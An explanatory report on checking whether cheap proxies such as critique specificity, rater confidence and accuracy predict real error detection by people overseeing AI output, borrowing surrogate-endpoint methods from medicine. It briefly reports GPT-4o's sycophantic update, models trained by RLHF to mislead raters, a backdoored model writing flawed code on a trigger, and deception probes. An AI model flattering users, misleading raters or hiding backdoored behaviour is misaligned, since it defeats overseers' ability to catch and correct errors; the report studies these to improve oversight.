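# Validating Proxy Measures of AI Oversight Against Real Error Detection

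## Oversight tools and the proxies used to judge them

AI oversight means checking what AI systems write and do so that people can correct mistakes and stop harmful actions. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute says oversight includes auditing models before deployment, monitoring their behaviour in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All of this eventually requires judging whether a particular output is acceptable. A person who makes that judgment is a rater.

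Developers also use such judgments to train their systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. The method is limited by the raters' ability to tell good answers from bad ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, called this a fundamental limitation of RLHF and expected models to reach a point where even seasoned experts could not reliably assess their work.

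AI is already more accurate than ordinary raters on some tasks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models, using their own online research. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with a search engine. The raters had no special skill in fact-checking, and the same pool reached 82.7% after practice, so the gap is not fixed. The raters also beat the AI, 71.3% to 60.5%, on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. People who are less accurate than the AI on average can still have knowledge it lacks, which is one reason to help raters rather than simply replace them.

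Research on helping them is called "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight". It has had limited uptake so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

An oversight tool is anything that helps a person or a model judge AI output. A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique pointing out alleged faults in the answer. One example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained on computer code. An AI explanation is a model's account of why an answer is right or wrong, or of the steps it took to reach the answer. This account may not match what the model actually did. In a debate, AI systems argue for competing answers and attack each other's claims in front of a judge. Debate aims to improve the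 human judgments that developers use in training, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Simpler tools include search aids that fetch sources and leave the judging to the rater.

Some of these tools make some people more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after it. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of their fact-checking assistant on the sentences that were hardest for the AI. Only one version, which showed search results and quoted evidence without the AI's opinion, raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. A one-turn debate did not. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether an oversight tool helps, and the experimenter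 has to decide what to measure.

### From tool to result

An oversight tool produces text that changes what the rater believes about the output. Based on that belief, the rater reaches a verdict, usually to accept or reject the output. The verdict becomes a label in a training set, or it blocks an action that an AI system was about to take. The label or the block then changes how the deployed system behaves.

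An example from McAleese and colleagues illustrates the first steps. A user wants a Python function that opens files only inside one permitted directory. ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with the directory's name, and CriticGPT comments that this is insecure because a user could bypass the check with a similarly named directory. Suppose a rater must then score the solution. The comment helps if the rater understands and believes it and marks the solution down, and if the low score carries enough weight in training to make the next model less prone to the mistake. The rater may instead dismiss a correct comment as a quibble, or believe a false comment and reject a sound solution.

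The later steps can go wrong even when there are many verdicts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, with several changes that included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The users' verdicts had reached the deployed system as intended, but many users were probably judging how pleasant an answer was.

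Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and a refusal stops the command immediately. The weak step is the user's decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts.

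Developers want an oversight tool to help raters catch real errors that somebody then acts on. This is the true outcome, although exactly what should count as catching an error takes some working out. Measuring it is expensive because the experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong when the rater does not. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code, and other contractors then took a median of about fifty minutes to review each example. It is much cheaper to measure an earlier step and treat it as a sign of the steps that follow. An intermediate measure used in place of the true outcome is called a proxy.

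| Proxy | Place on the chain | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Critique specificity | Text | Whether the critique names a definite fault in a definite place |
| Comprehensiveness | Text | Whether the critique leaves out any clear and severe problem |
| Preference between critiques | Between text and belief | Which of several critiques people think better |
| Rater confidence | Belief | How sure raters feel of their judgment |
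| Agreement | Verdict | How often a rater's verdict matches that of another rater or of an AI |
| Overall accuracy | Verdict | The share of all verdicts that are correct |

The proxies at the top of the table measure qualities of the critique's text, and a critique can score well on all of them without changing a rater's judgment. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) calls for critiques of video captions to be accurate, complete and constructive (explaining how to fix the fault). In that project the critique guides a model to a corrected caption, so its wording directly affects the result. When a rater has to act on the critique instead, the effect of these qualities is less direct. The qualities can also conflict. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to score higher on comprehensiveness but were also more likely to contain invented bugs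 and nitpicks.

Preference is harder to assess as a proxy. The contractors in that study rated four critiques of the same code side by side, and for code with known bugs they also had a description of the bug. This made their ratings more consistent, but a working rater reads one critique without knowing whether the code has a bug. The critique an informed person prefers may not be the one that leads an uninformed person to the right verdict. McAleese and colleagues also recorded whether a critique mentioned the known bug. That measure is much closer to the true outcome than preference is, though it still counts bugs mentioned in the text rather than bugs that a rater acted on.

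A single preference or quality score also doesn't show what the critique was about. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, notes that two reviews can earn similar overall scores while raising entirely different criticisms. In the study, expert scientists therefore judged each criticism separately for correctness, significance and supporting evidence.

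A rater can be confident and wrong, and visible activity is no better a guide to error detection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, concludes that the amount of interaction is not by itself evidence of effective oversight. Agreement can also mislead, because two raters who miss the same error still agree, as do a rater and an AI when the rater accepts the AI's mistake. Overall accuracy comes closest to the true outcome because it compares verdicts with the right answer, but it combines how often raters catch errors with how often they accept correct outputs, which a developer would want to know separately.

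### Counting the errors caught

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers from an AI system, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. A rater rejects 100 of the flawed answers, each for the right reason, and 80 of the sound ones.

The base rate is the share of outputs that are flawed, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that the rater rejects or flags for the right reason: 100 out of 200, or 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater wrongly rejects: 80 out of 800, or 10%. The rater has given 100 correct rejections and 720 correct acceptances, so overall accuracy is 820 out of 1,000, or 82%. In general, when every rejection of a flawed output is for the right reason,

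accuracy = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate),

which in this case is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would be 80% accurate. A rater who caught half of the flawed answers but wrongly rejected 80 sound ones would be 82% accurate. A rater who rejected only 20 answers, all of them flawed, would also be 82% accurate, with a detection rate of 10%. If a tool lowered a rater's detection rate from 50% to 10% in this way, overall accuracy would not change, but 80 more flawed answers would get through.

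Accuracy also depends on the base rate of errors. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 answers are flawed, and the first rater still catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects a tenth of the sound answers. The rater now catches 25 errors and raises 95 false alarms. Accuracy rises to 88% even though the rater has not improved, and about four in five rejections are now mistakes. Experimenters who plant errors choose the base rate, often one flawed item for every sound one, so the accuracy they report may not carry over to settings where errors are rarer.

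The detection rate is not enough on its own either, because a rater can catch every error by rejecting everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in five language models used in place of human raters. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. The researchers varied how detailed an account the recommending assistant appeared to give of its checking. The detection rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the most detailed one, and 98% of the catches named the criterion that the recommendation had broken. In the most susceptible model, however, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. An experimenter who planted errors and counted only the catches would have missed this increase. The errors were easy to catch because a customer review that exposed the fault was always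 in view, so near-perfect detection should not be expected elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues describe the difference in terms of signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, or how well a judge can tell flawed work from sound, from the criterion, or how much evidence of a fault the judge needs before rejecting. A judge may reject more work because of higher sensitivity or a lower criterion, and telling which requires both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Anthropic reports a detection rate of 13.6% without a false alarm rate, so we don't know how often the same testers refused safe commands. With detection that low, the testers were clearly not too suspicious in general.

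### The question from medicine

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe. They call a proxy a surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), which the US drug regulator and medical research agency maintain together, defines it as an endpoint that substitutes in a clinical trial for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives".

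Blood pressure is a familiar example of a proxy. Doctors prescribe drugs for high blood pressure mainly to prevent strokes and heart attacks, but most patients in a trial will have neither while it lasts. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. After a median of about four years, 4.0% of the participants had had a stroke. A trial therefore needs thousands of people and years of follow-up to count strokes, but it can soon get a blood pressure reading from every participant.

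Using blood pressure as a stand-in for cardiovascular outcomes is defensible because the trials measured both. In the pooled data, a 5 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) went with a 13% lower risk of stroke, and treatments reduced cardiovascular risk in proportion to how much they lowered pressure. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) accordingly lists blood pressure reduction as a validated surrogate for stroke, heart attack and death. A surrogate can be better validated for one outcome than for another. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, tested the relation formally in 18 trials. They could calculate how large a fall in pressure was enough to predict fewer strokes, but could not do the same for deaths.

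The working group grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" one has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and a validated one has strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. This means that when a treatment changes the surrogate, the outcome must change with it. Showing that patients with lower readings tend to do better is not enough. The working group cites heart drugs that improved a well-established warning sign but increased deaths.

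In AI oversight, the oversight tool corresponds to the treatment, the proxy to the blood pressure reading, and a caught error to a prevented stroke. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks the corresponding question about changes to AI products, namely whether an improvement on an offline test predicts an improvement for users. Developers usually validate such a test by checking that its scores agree with human judgments. Schultzberg argues that this does not answer the question, because it does not show what happens when somebody changes the product.

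The question for oversight is when a gain in a proxy means the rater catches more errors. Suppose the rater with the 1,000 answers was catching 100 of the 200 flawed ones and wrongly rejecting 80 sound ones, and then gets a new critic model. Its critiques are more specific than the old ones, people prefer them, and the rater feels more confident in each verdict. These proxies are useful if their rise lets a developer predict, without checking all 1,000 answers again, whether the number of flawed answers caught and the number of sound answers rejected will each rise or fall.

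## What counts as catching an error

Before claiming that a critic model helps a rater catch more errors, an experimenter has to decide what a catch is and find out which outputs were really wrong. Suppose a rater reviews a program that deletes the wrong files whenever a folder's name contains a space. "Catching" this error could mean any of four things:

- The rater notices the fault, and can say what is wrong and where.
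- The rater gives the right verdict by marking the program as unacceptable.
- The decision changes: a program that would have gone into the product stays out.
- The result improves. No user loses files, or the next model trained on the rater's labels writes fewer programs like this one.

The detection rate counts the second outcome only when the first also occurs, since the rater has to reject the program for the right reason. Each outcome can be used as a proxy for the next, but can be misleading when used that way.

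A reviewer can notice a fault without reporting it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers with one deliberate error each. In some failures, the reviewer identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. A reviewer can also reach the right verdict without noticing the fault. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had twelve language models review circuit designs written as code. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%, so counting verdicts alone would have nearly doubled its apparent detection rate.

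Good criticism may also leave decisions unchanged. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, but most reviewers said the AI reviews had not changed their evaluation of the paper. Some of them may have been right already, so an experimenter should look at the cases where the decision would have been wrong without the AI review. Counting edits doesn't identify these cases. In a randomised study at another conference, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), 26.6% of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews updated them. Interviews and revision records in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) suggest that such updates mostly added detail or clarity.

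Evidence on the fourth outcome is scarcer. Google offered authors an AI review of their papers before the deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among authors who answered a survey, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said the tool had found significant theoretical errors that took over an hour to fix. Among the ICML respondents, 31% ran new experiments. These authors went beyond noticing a problem and changed their papers. But they were a minority of those who used the tool, and we cannot tell from the survey how many errors remained in the finished papers.

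The later outcomes matter more, but they depend on many things besides the oversight tool, so detecting an effect on them takes a larger experiment. The best outcome to measure depends on how a developer uses the verdict. If a rater's label goes straight into training, the verdict is already the decision, whereas a verdict that only advises somebody else may have no effect.

### Experts checking an AI judge

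Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured two of these outcomes in the same people. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored twelve teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the scores and reasons given by EduPanel, an AI judge, and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. They could also revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

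The experts gave the 26 valid planted errors a mean agreement rating of 2.73, compared with 3.85 for 80 correct AI scores. Dong and Lin's team summarised this difference as an AUC (area under the curve, also called AUROC) of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct output, with a tie counted as half. For example, if two planted errors are rated 2 and 4 and two correct outputs are rated 3 and 5, the error has the lower rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, rating every error below every correct output gives 1, and the reverse gives 0.

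To draw the curve, an experimenter turns ratings into verdicts by choosing a cut-off, such as counting only a rating of 1 as a rejection, or ratings of 1 and 2. Each cut-off gives one detection rate and one false alarm rate, and the curve plots these pairs. When ratings of 1 and 2 count as rejections, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors with a false alarm rate of 10%. The AUC of 0.77 describes how well the ratings separate flawed from sound outputs across all cut-offs, not the share of errors caught, so a rater with a high AUC can still accept nearly everything. The experts caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

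The experts revised their own scores in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. The revision rates are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because the experts had already scored the videos alone, and an expert whose first score was right should leave it unchanged after seeing a planted error. A clearer test would let the AI's score stand unless the expert overrode it, so that an expert who noticed an error but didn't act would leave a wrong score in place.

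### Where the right answers come from

Whichever outcome an experimenter picks, somebody has to know which outputs are flawed, and the most convenient way to know is to plant the flaws. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 machine learning manuscripts and left the contradicting evidence in place, so that a careful reviewer could find every error. Two older open-weight models then reviewed the manuscripts. An error counted as caught only if the review identified both its location and its nature. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims. With the ordinary prompt, they never caught a reversed trend, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. They also gave unaltered manuscripts average scores of 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10,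 even in a group that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average.

Newer models do much better on other sets of planted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, injected 357 errors into 30 recent preprints. The best single-model reviewer without tools caught 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93.

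These rates also depend on who planted the errors. The models caught nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. Litvak sampled evenly across kinds of error because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. An answer key of planted errors also can't show whether a reviewer's other complaints are right. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check the ones that matched no planted error. To address this, Zubeldia and colleagues also had reviewers read clean copies, and checked the complaints about those.

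Experimenters can instead use errors that people have already found. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and the best model at the time found 21.1% of them. Jayaram and colleagues report that a single call to a newer model found 55.2% of a subset of 29 errors, all in proofs or equations, and that Google's multi-step tool found 89.7%. They used a more flexible grader and a narrower set of errors, so better models don't explain all of the improvement. Still, AI reviewers can find many serious errors that nobody planted.

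A collection like this leaves out the errors that nobody has found, which may be the hardest to find. The records can also be vague. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) began with 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. The researchers kept the 2,190 whose withdrawal notes clearly identified the error, then removed more, including papers whose errors a reader could not see in the manuscript, such as a bug in the code.

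Another option is to give experts more time than the raters will have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used reading questions that three to five people had answered without a time limit, then gave its raters three minutes each. This works if the raters lack time, but fails when the experts all miss the same error. In the EduPanel study, one video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve experts accepted it when they scored alone, but the AI judge flagged the mistake. The reference scores in that study came from a single researcher who had read the AI's comments, so they were not fully independent of the system under test.

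A fourth method, for programs, is to run them. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. Tests can miss faults on inputs that nobody tried, and they cannot be used on a research plan or an essay. Sound work can also fail them. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty circuit designs worked correctly and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the errors that the AI reviewers had apparently missed.

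### Planted and natural errors

Much of the evidence on oversight tools comes from planted errors because they are convenient. The strongest reason for caution about relying on them comes from an experiment with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared, and a probe detected the flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. But a similar probe did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on a model that had gone through ordinary RLHF and become better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

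The two models' faults had different origins, and a probe may not detect both equally well. A trigger switches on the planted behaviour, and a probe may detect that switch. A model that writes a bad program after ordinary training may have no internal sign that the program is bad.

Later results are mixed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work in which probes had a mean AUC of 0.376, worse than guessing, on models trained further with automatically checked rewards. Its own experiments suggest that the choice of examples used to fit the probes explains some of these failures. Probes fitted only on examples where the model complied had an AUC near zero, ranking true and false answers almost exactly backwards. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples reached 1.000, even on a model that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it. Probes can therefore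 sometimes detect natural faults, but a probe that works on one kind of deception needs to be tested again on another.

Mahmud provides the cleanest comparison for error detection. He used three versions of each of 42 circuit designs: one correct, one with a planted bug, and one with a real bug made by a code-writing model. In 504 reviews of each buggy version, the twelve reviewers missed the real bug 28 times (5.6%) and the planted bug 9 times (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions. Mahmud suggests that reviewers missed more of the real bugs because these sit inside code written to look right, whereas a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

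Other studies find much larger gaps between planted and real errors, but their comparisons are less controlled. The review system in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) caught over 70% of the most serious contradictions planted in AI papers, but only 16% to 26% of the errors in withdrawn papers, depending on how strictly a match was defined. However, the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, and some withdrawal notes were vague. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models on planted bugs and on real bug fixes. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that were correct, fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real ones. But the typical real change was 117 lines long, compared with five lines for the typical planted one, and a program generated the answer key for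 the real bugs.

The ranking of the tools can also change. In Kumar's comparison, Minimax M2.7 came second of the five models on planted bugs and last on real ones. This is weak evidence, because the scores on real bugs were all close to zero. But a developer choosing a tool needs to know which one helps more with real errors, and a ranking based on planted errors may not show that.

Making planted errors look realistic may not be enough. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people took 83.7% of the machine-made submissions for human work and rated their errors as more plausible than those of real students. Yet the machine-made errors were cleaner and less varied. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) copied the errors that small models made in multiplication. Their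 planted errors included at least 95% of the natural ones, digit for digit. After training on planted errors, one model recognised 83% of new planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Another recognised 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones. These were small models checking their own arithmetic, so the figures may not apply to human raters. But the results show that the context in which an error arises can affect whether it is recognised, even when the error is the same.

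Experimenters who plant errors should therefore include some natural ones in the same kind of material, and report the two detection rates separately.

### Outputs that nobody can check

Oversight matters most for work that no person can reliably judge, and such work has no answer key. One could therefore object that experiments with known answers test oversight tools on the wrong kind of work.

The usual reply is that an experiment only needs a rater who cannot easily judge the output and an experimenter who can. Wen and colleagues created this gap by limiting their raters' time and withholding the full set of program tests. Experimenters can also widen the gap in steps, for example by developing a tool on questions a schoolchild could check and then testing it on questions only a specialist could check. If the tool's benefit shrinks as the questions get harder, developers should not count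 on it for questions harder than those tested. If the benefit holds, they have some reason to expect it to hold for slightly harder questions.

This reply has limits. A tool may affect hurried raters, who could understand the answer with more time, differently from raters judging work beyond human understanding. Tasks with checkable answers also tend to be narrower than the plans and research judgments that developers worry about. Going from the hardest checkable task to an uncheckable one is still an extrapolation, and there is reason for caution because detection rates differed between planted and natural errors even when the task stayed the same.

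Some errors are discovered later, when a deployed program fails or a mathematician finds a gap in a proof. Developers who keep their raters' verdicts can then score them, but only on the errors that somebody eventually finds.

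## Whether a proxy carries the whole effect of a tool

An experimenter who knows which outputs are flawed can measure both a proxy and the detection rate in the same study, with and without the oversight tool. If raters catch more errors in the cases that score well on the proxy, the two are correlated, but this doesn't show that the proxy carries the tool's whole effect. In the 1980s some statisticians relied on such a correlation to define a surrogate endpoint, which they described as a convenient measure correlated well enough with the outcome to replace it. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition.

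Prentice defined a surrogate in terms of tests of the null hypothesis, the assumption that a treatment makes no difference. A measure is a surrogate for an outcome if a test of whether the treatment changes the measure is also a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. If the specificity of critiques were a surrogate for the detection rate, a developer could test whether a critic model makes critiques more specific and know from the result whether it changes the detection rate. Prentice left the size of the change out of the definition because a yes-or-no link is easier to apply.

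To make the definition checkable, Prentice added a condition, which Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, simplified for outcomes that either happen or don't. For an oversight tool it is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S),

where Y is whether the rater catches the error, S is the value of the proxy, and T is whether the rater has the tool. The left side is the probability of a catch given both the proxy and the tool, and the right side is the probability given the proxy alone. In words, once we know how specific a critique is, learning whether the rater had the tool tells us nothing more about whether the rater caught the error.

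If a proxy carries a tool's whole effect on the detection rate, the tool can't change that rate without changing the proxy. Inferring a change in the detection rate from a change in the proxy also requires that the proxy predict detection and that the tool's changes to the proxy not cancel out.

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives an example in which treatment changes the surrogate but not the proportion of patients who have the outcome. The surrogate has three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome, whether or not they were treated. Of 500 untreated patients, 50 are at the lowest level, 300 in the middle and 150 at the top. Treatment moves patients out of the middle in both directions, changing these numbers to 150, 100 and 250. The two shifts cancel out, so 56% of patients have the outcome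 in both groups. This cannot happen with a surrogate that has only two values and predicts the outcome.

### A critic that makes critiques more specific

Suppose raters review flawed programs. For each program they write a critique and then accept or reject the program. Some raters work unaided, and others have a critic model that suggests possible faults. Unaided raters write a specific critique 30% of the time. They catch the error in 70% of the programs for which their critique is specific and in 30% of those for which it is vague, so their detection rate is

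0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, or 42%.

With the critic model, 70% of critiques are specific. If Prentice's condition holds, specific and vague critiques go with the same detection rates as before and only the mix changes:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58%.

The gain of 16 points is the 40-point rise in specificity multiplied by the 40-point gap in detection between specific and vague critiques.

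Now suppose that aided raters who write a specific critique catch the error only 45% of the time, perhaps because the critic model sometimes describes a definite fault that isn't there. Their detection rate is

0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.405, or 40.5%.

With the tool, specificity more than doubles, but raters catch slightly fewer errors. A developer who looked only at the correlation would miss this, because raters in both groups still catch more errors when their critiques are specific (70% against 30% without the tool, and 45% against 30% with it). The problem appears only when the developer compares specific critiques across the two groups, where the catch rate falls from 70% to 45%.

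In medicine, the condition fails when a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Prentice's examples include cancer drugs that shrink tumours but have life-threatening side effects. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same difficulty for AI models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For the model's score to be a surrogate, the model must predict heart failure accurately, and the recording must also reflect the way the treatment changes the risk of heart failure.

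Defining a proxy better can sometimes fix it. Prentice considered using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside the category have little risk of dying from the disease, but strict enough that women inside it have the same risk whether or not they were screened, and meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

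"Specific" may also be too broad a category for critiques. Suppose that, with or without the tool, raters catch the error 90% of the time when a specific critique names the real fault and 20% of the time when it names a false one. If 71% of unaided specific critiques name the real fault but only 36% of aided ones do, raters given specific critiques will catch the error 70% of the time without the tool and 45% with it, as in the example. A proxy that sorted critiques into three groups (vague, specific but wrong, and specific and correct) would then satisfy Prentice's condition. But somebody would have to know the real fault to score it, so the proxy would save much less work.

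### How much of the effect the proxy explains

Prentice's condition is all or nothing, and few proxies are likely to satisfy it exactly. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect).

The unadjusted effect is the difference in outcome between the treated and untreated groups. The adjusted effect is the difference that remains between treated and untreated people with the same value of the surrogate. If no difference remains, the proportion is 1.

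In the example, the unadjusted effect is the change from a detection rate of 42%. The adjusted effect is the average of two differences in detection rate between aided and unaided raters, one for specific critiques and one for vague ones. The two differences get equal weight here if there are as many aided reviews as unaided ones. If the detection rate for aided specific critiques is 45%, the difference is −25 points for specific critiques and 0 for vague ones, so the adjusted effect is −12.5 points. The table also shows results for other rates.

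| Detection rate with aided specific critiques | Detection rate with the tool | Unadjusted effect (points) | Adjusted effect (points) | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | +23 | +5 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 58% | +16 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 51% | +9 | −5 | 1.56 |
| 45% | 40.5% | −1.5 | −12.5 | −7.33 |

A true proportion must lie between 0 and 1, but the formula gives 1.56 at 60% and −7.33 at 45%. The figure exceeds 1 when the adjusted and unadjusted effects have opposite signs. This happens at 60%, where the tool raises detection overall even though its specific critiques are less useful than unaided ones. The figure falls below 0 when the two effects have the same sign and the adjusted one is larger. At 45%, the gain from more specific critiques almost cancels the loss from worse ones, so the unadjusted effect is small, and dividing by it produces a large negative figure.

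Freedman and colleagues' procedure first tests for an interaction, meaning that the treatment's effect differs between levels of the surrogate. An interaction is strong evidence against the surrogate, so the procedure can stop there without calculating the proportion. Three of these four cases have an interaction, because the tool changes detection for specific critiques but not for vague ones. With enough data, the test would detect it and the proportion would not be calculated, but in a small study the test may well miss it.

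Their own example was a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men followed for an average of 7.4 years. Heart attacks or deaths from heart disease occurred in 6.9% of the treated men and 8.8% of the others. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year halved the estimated effect, so the proportion explained was 0.50. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so cholesterol could explain almost none of the effect or all of it.

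The interval is so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Freedman and colleagues advise an effect of at least four standard errors. Even then, if the surrogate really explains the whole effect, a study has at best about a 92% chance of showing that it explains more than half, and a 25% chance of showing that it explains more than three quarters. In the specificity example, a gain from 42% to 58% measured on 100 flawed programs per group is 2.3 standard errors. Reaching four would take about 300 programs per group, or nearly 1,000 if the gain were 9 points. Buyse and Molenberghs add that researchers who have already measured the effect on the true outcome this precisely may no longer need a surrogate.

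The share of an effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Freedman and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the surrogate explains 50% of the effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured as excess odds. Measuring the surrogate unreliably makes it appear to explain less than it does, because the adjustment for it is then incomplete. A developer who has one person grade each critique for specificity would have this problem if a second person often graded the same critiques differently.

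### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs argued that the proportion explained mixes two quantities that are better kept separate, which they call the relative effect and the adjusted association. The relative effect is the ratio of the treatment's effect on the outcome to its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is how closely the surrogate and the outcome are related among people given the same treatment.

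In the specificity example, the relative effect in percentage points is 16 ÷ 40 = 0.40 if Prentice's condition holds. Detection then rises 4 points for every 10-point rise in specificity. If the detection rate with aided specific critiques is 45%, the relative effect is −1.5 ÷ 40, or about −0.04, and more specificity brings no gain in detection. Buyse and Molenberghs use log odds for yes-or-no outcomes, which gives 0.38 and −0.04. The relative effect is more useful than a "proportion" of −7.33 to a developer deciding whether to adopt a tool.

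The adjusted association can be expressed as an odds ratio, where the odds of catching an error are the probability of catching it divided by the probability of missing it. For unaided raters, the odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3 with a specific critique and 0.3 ÷ 0.7 with a vague one, a ratio of 5.4. For aided raters in the 45% case, the ratio is 1.9. Both ratios are above 1 even though the tool lowers the detection rate. The adjusted association is an individual-level measure that can help predict which errors a rater will catch, but it does not show what effect a tool will have.

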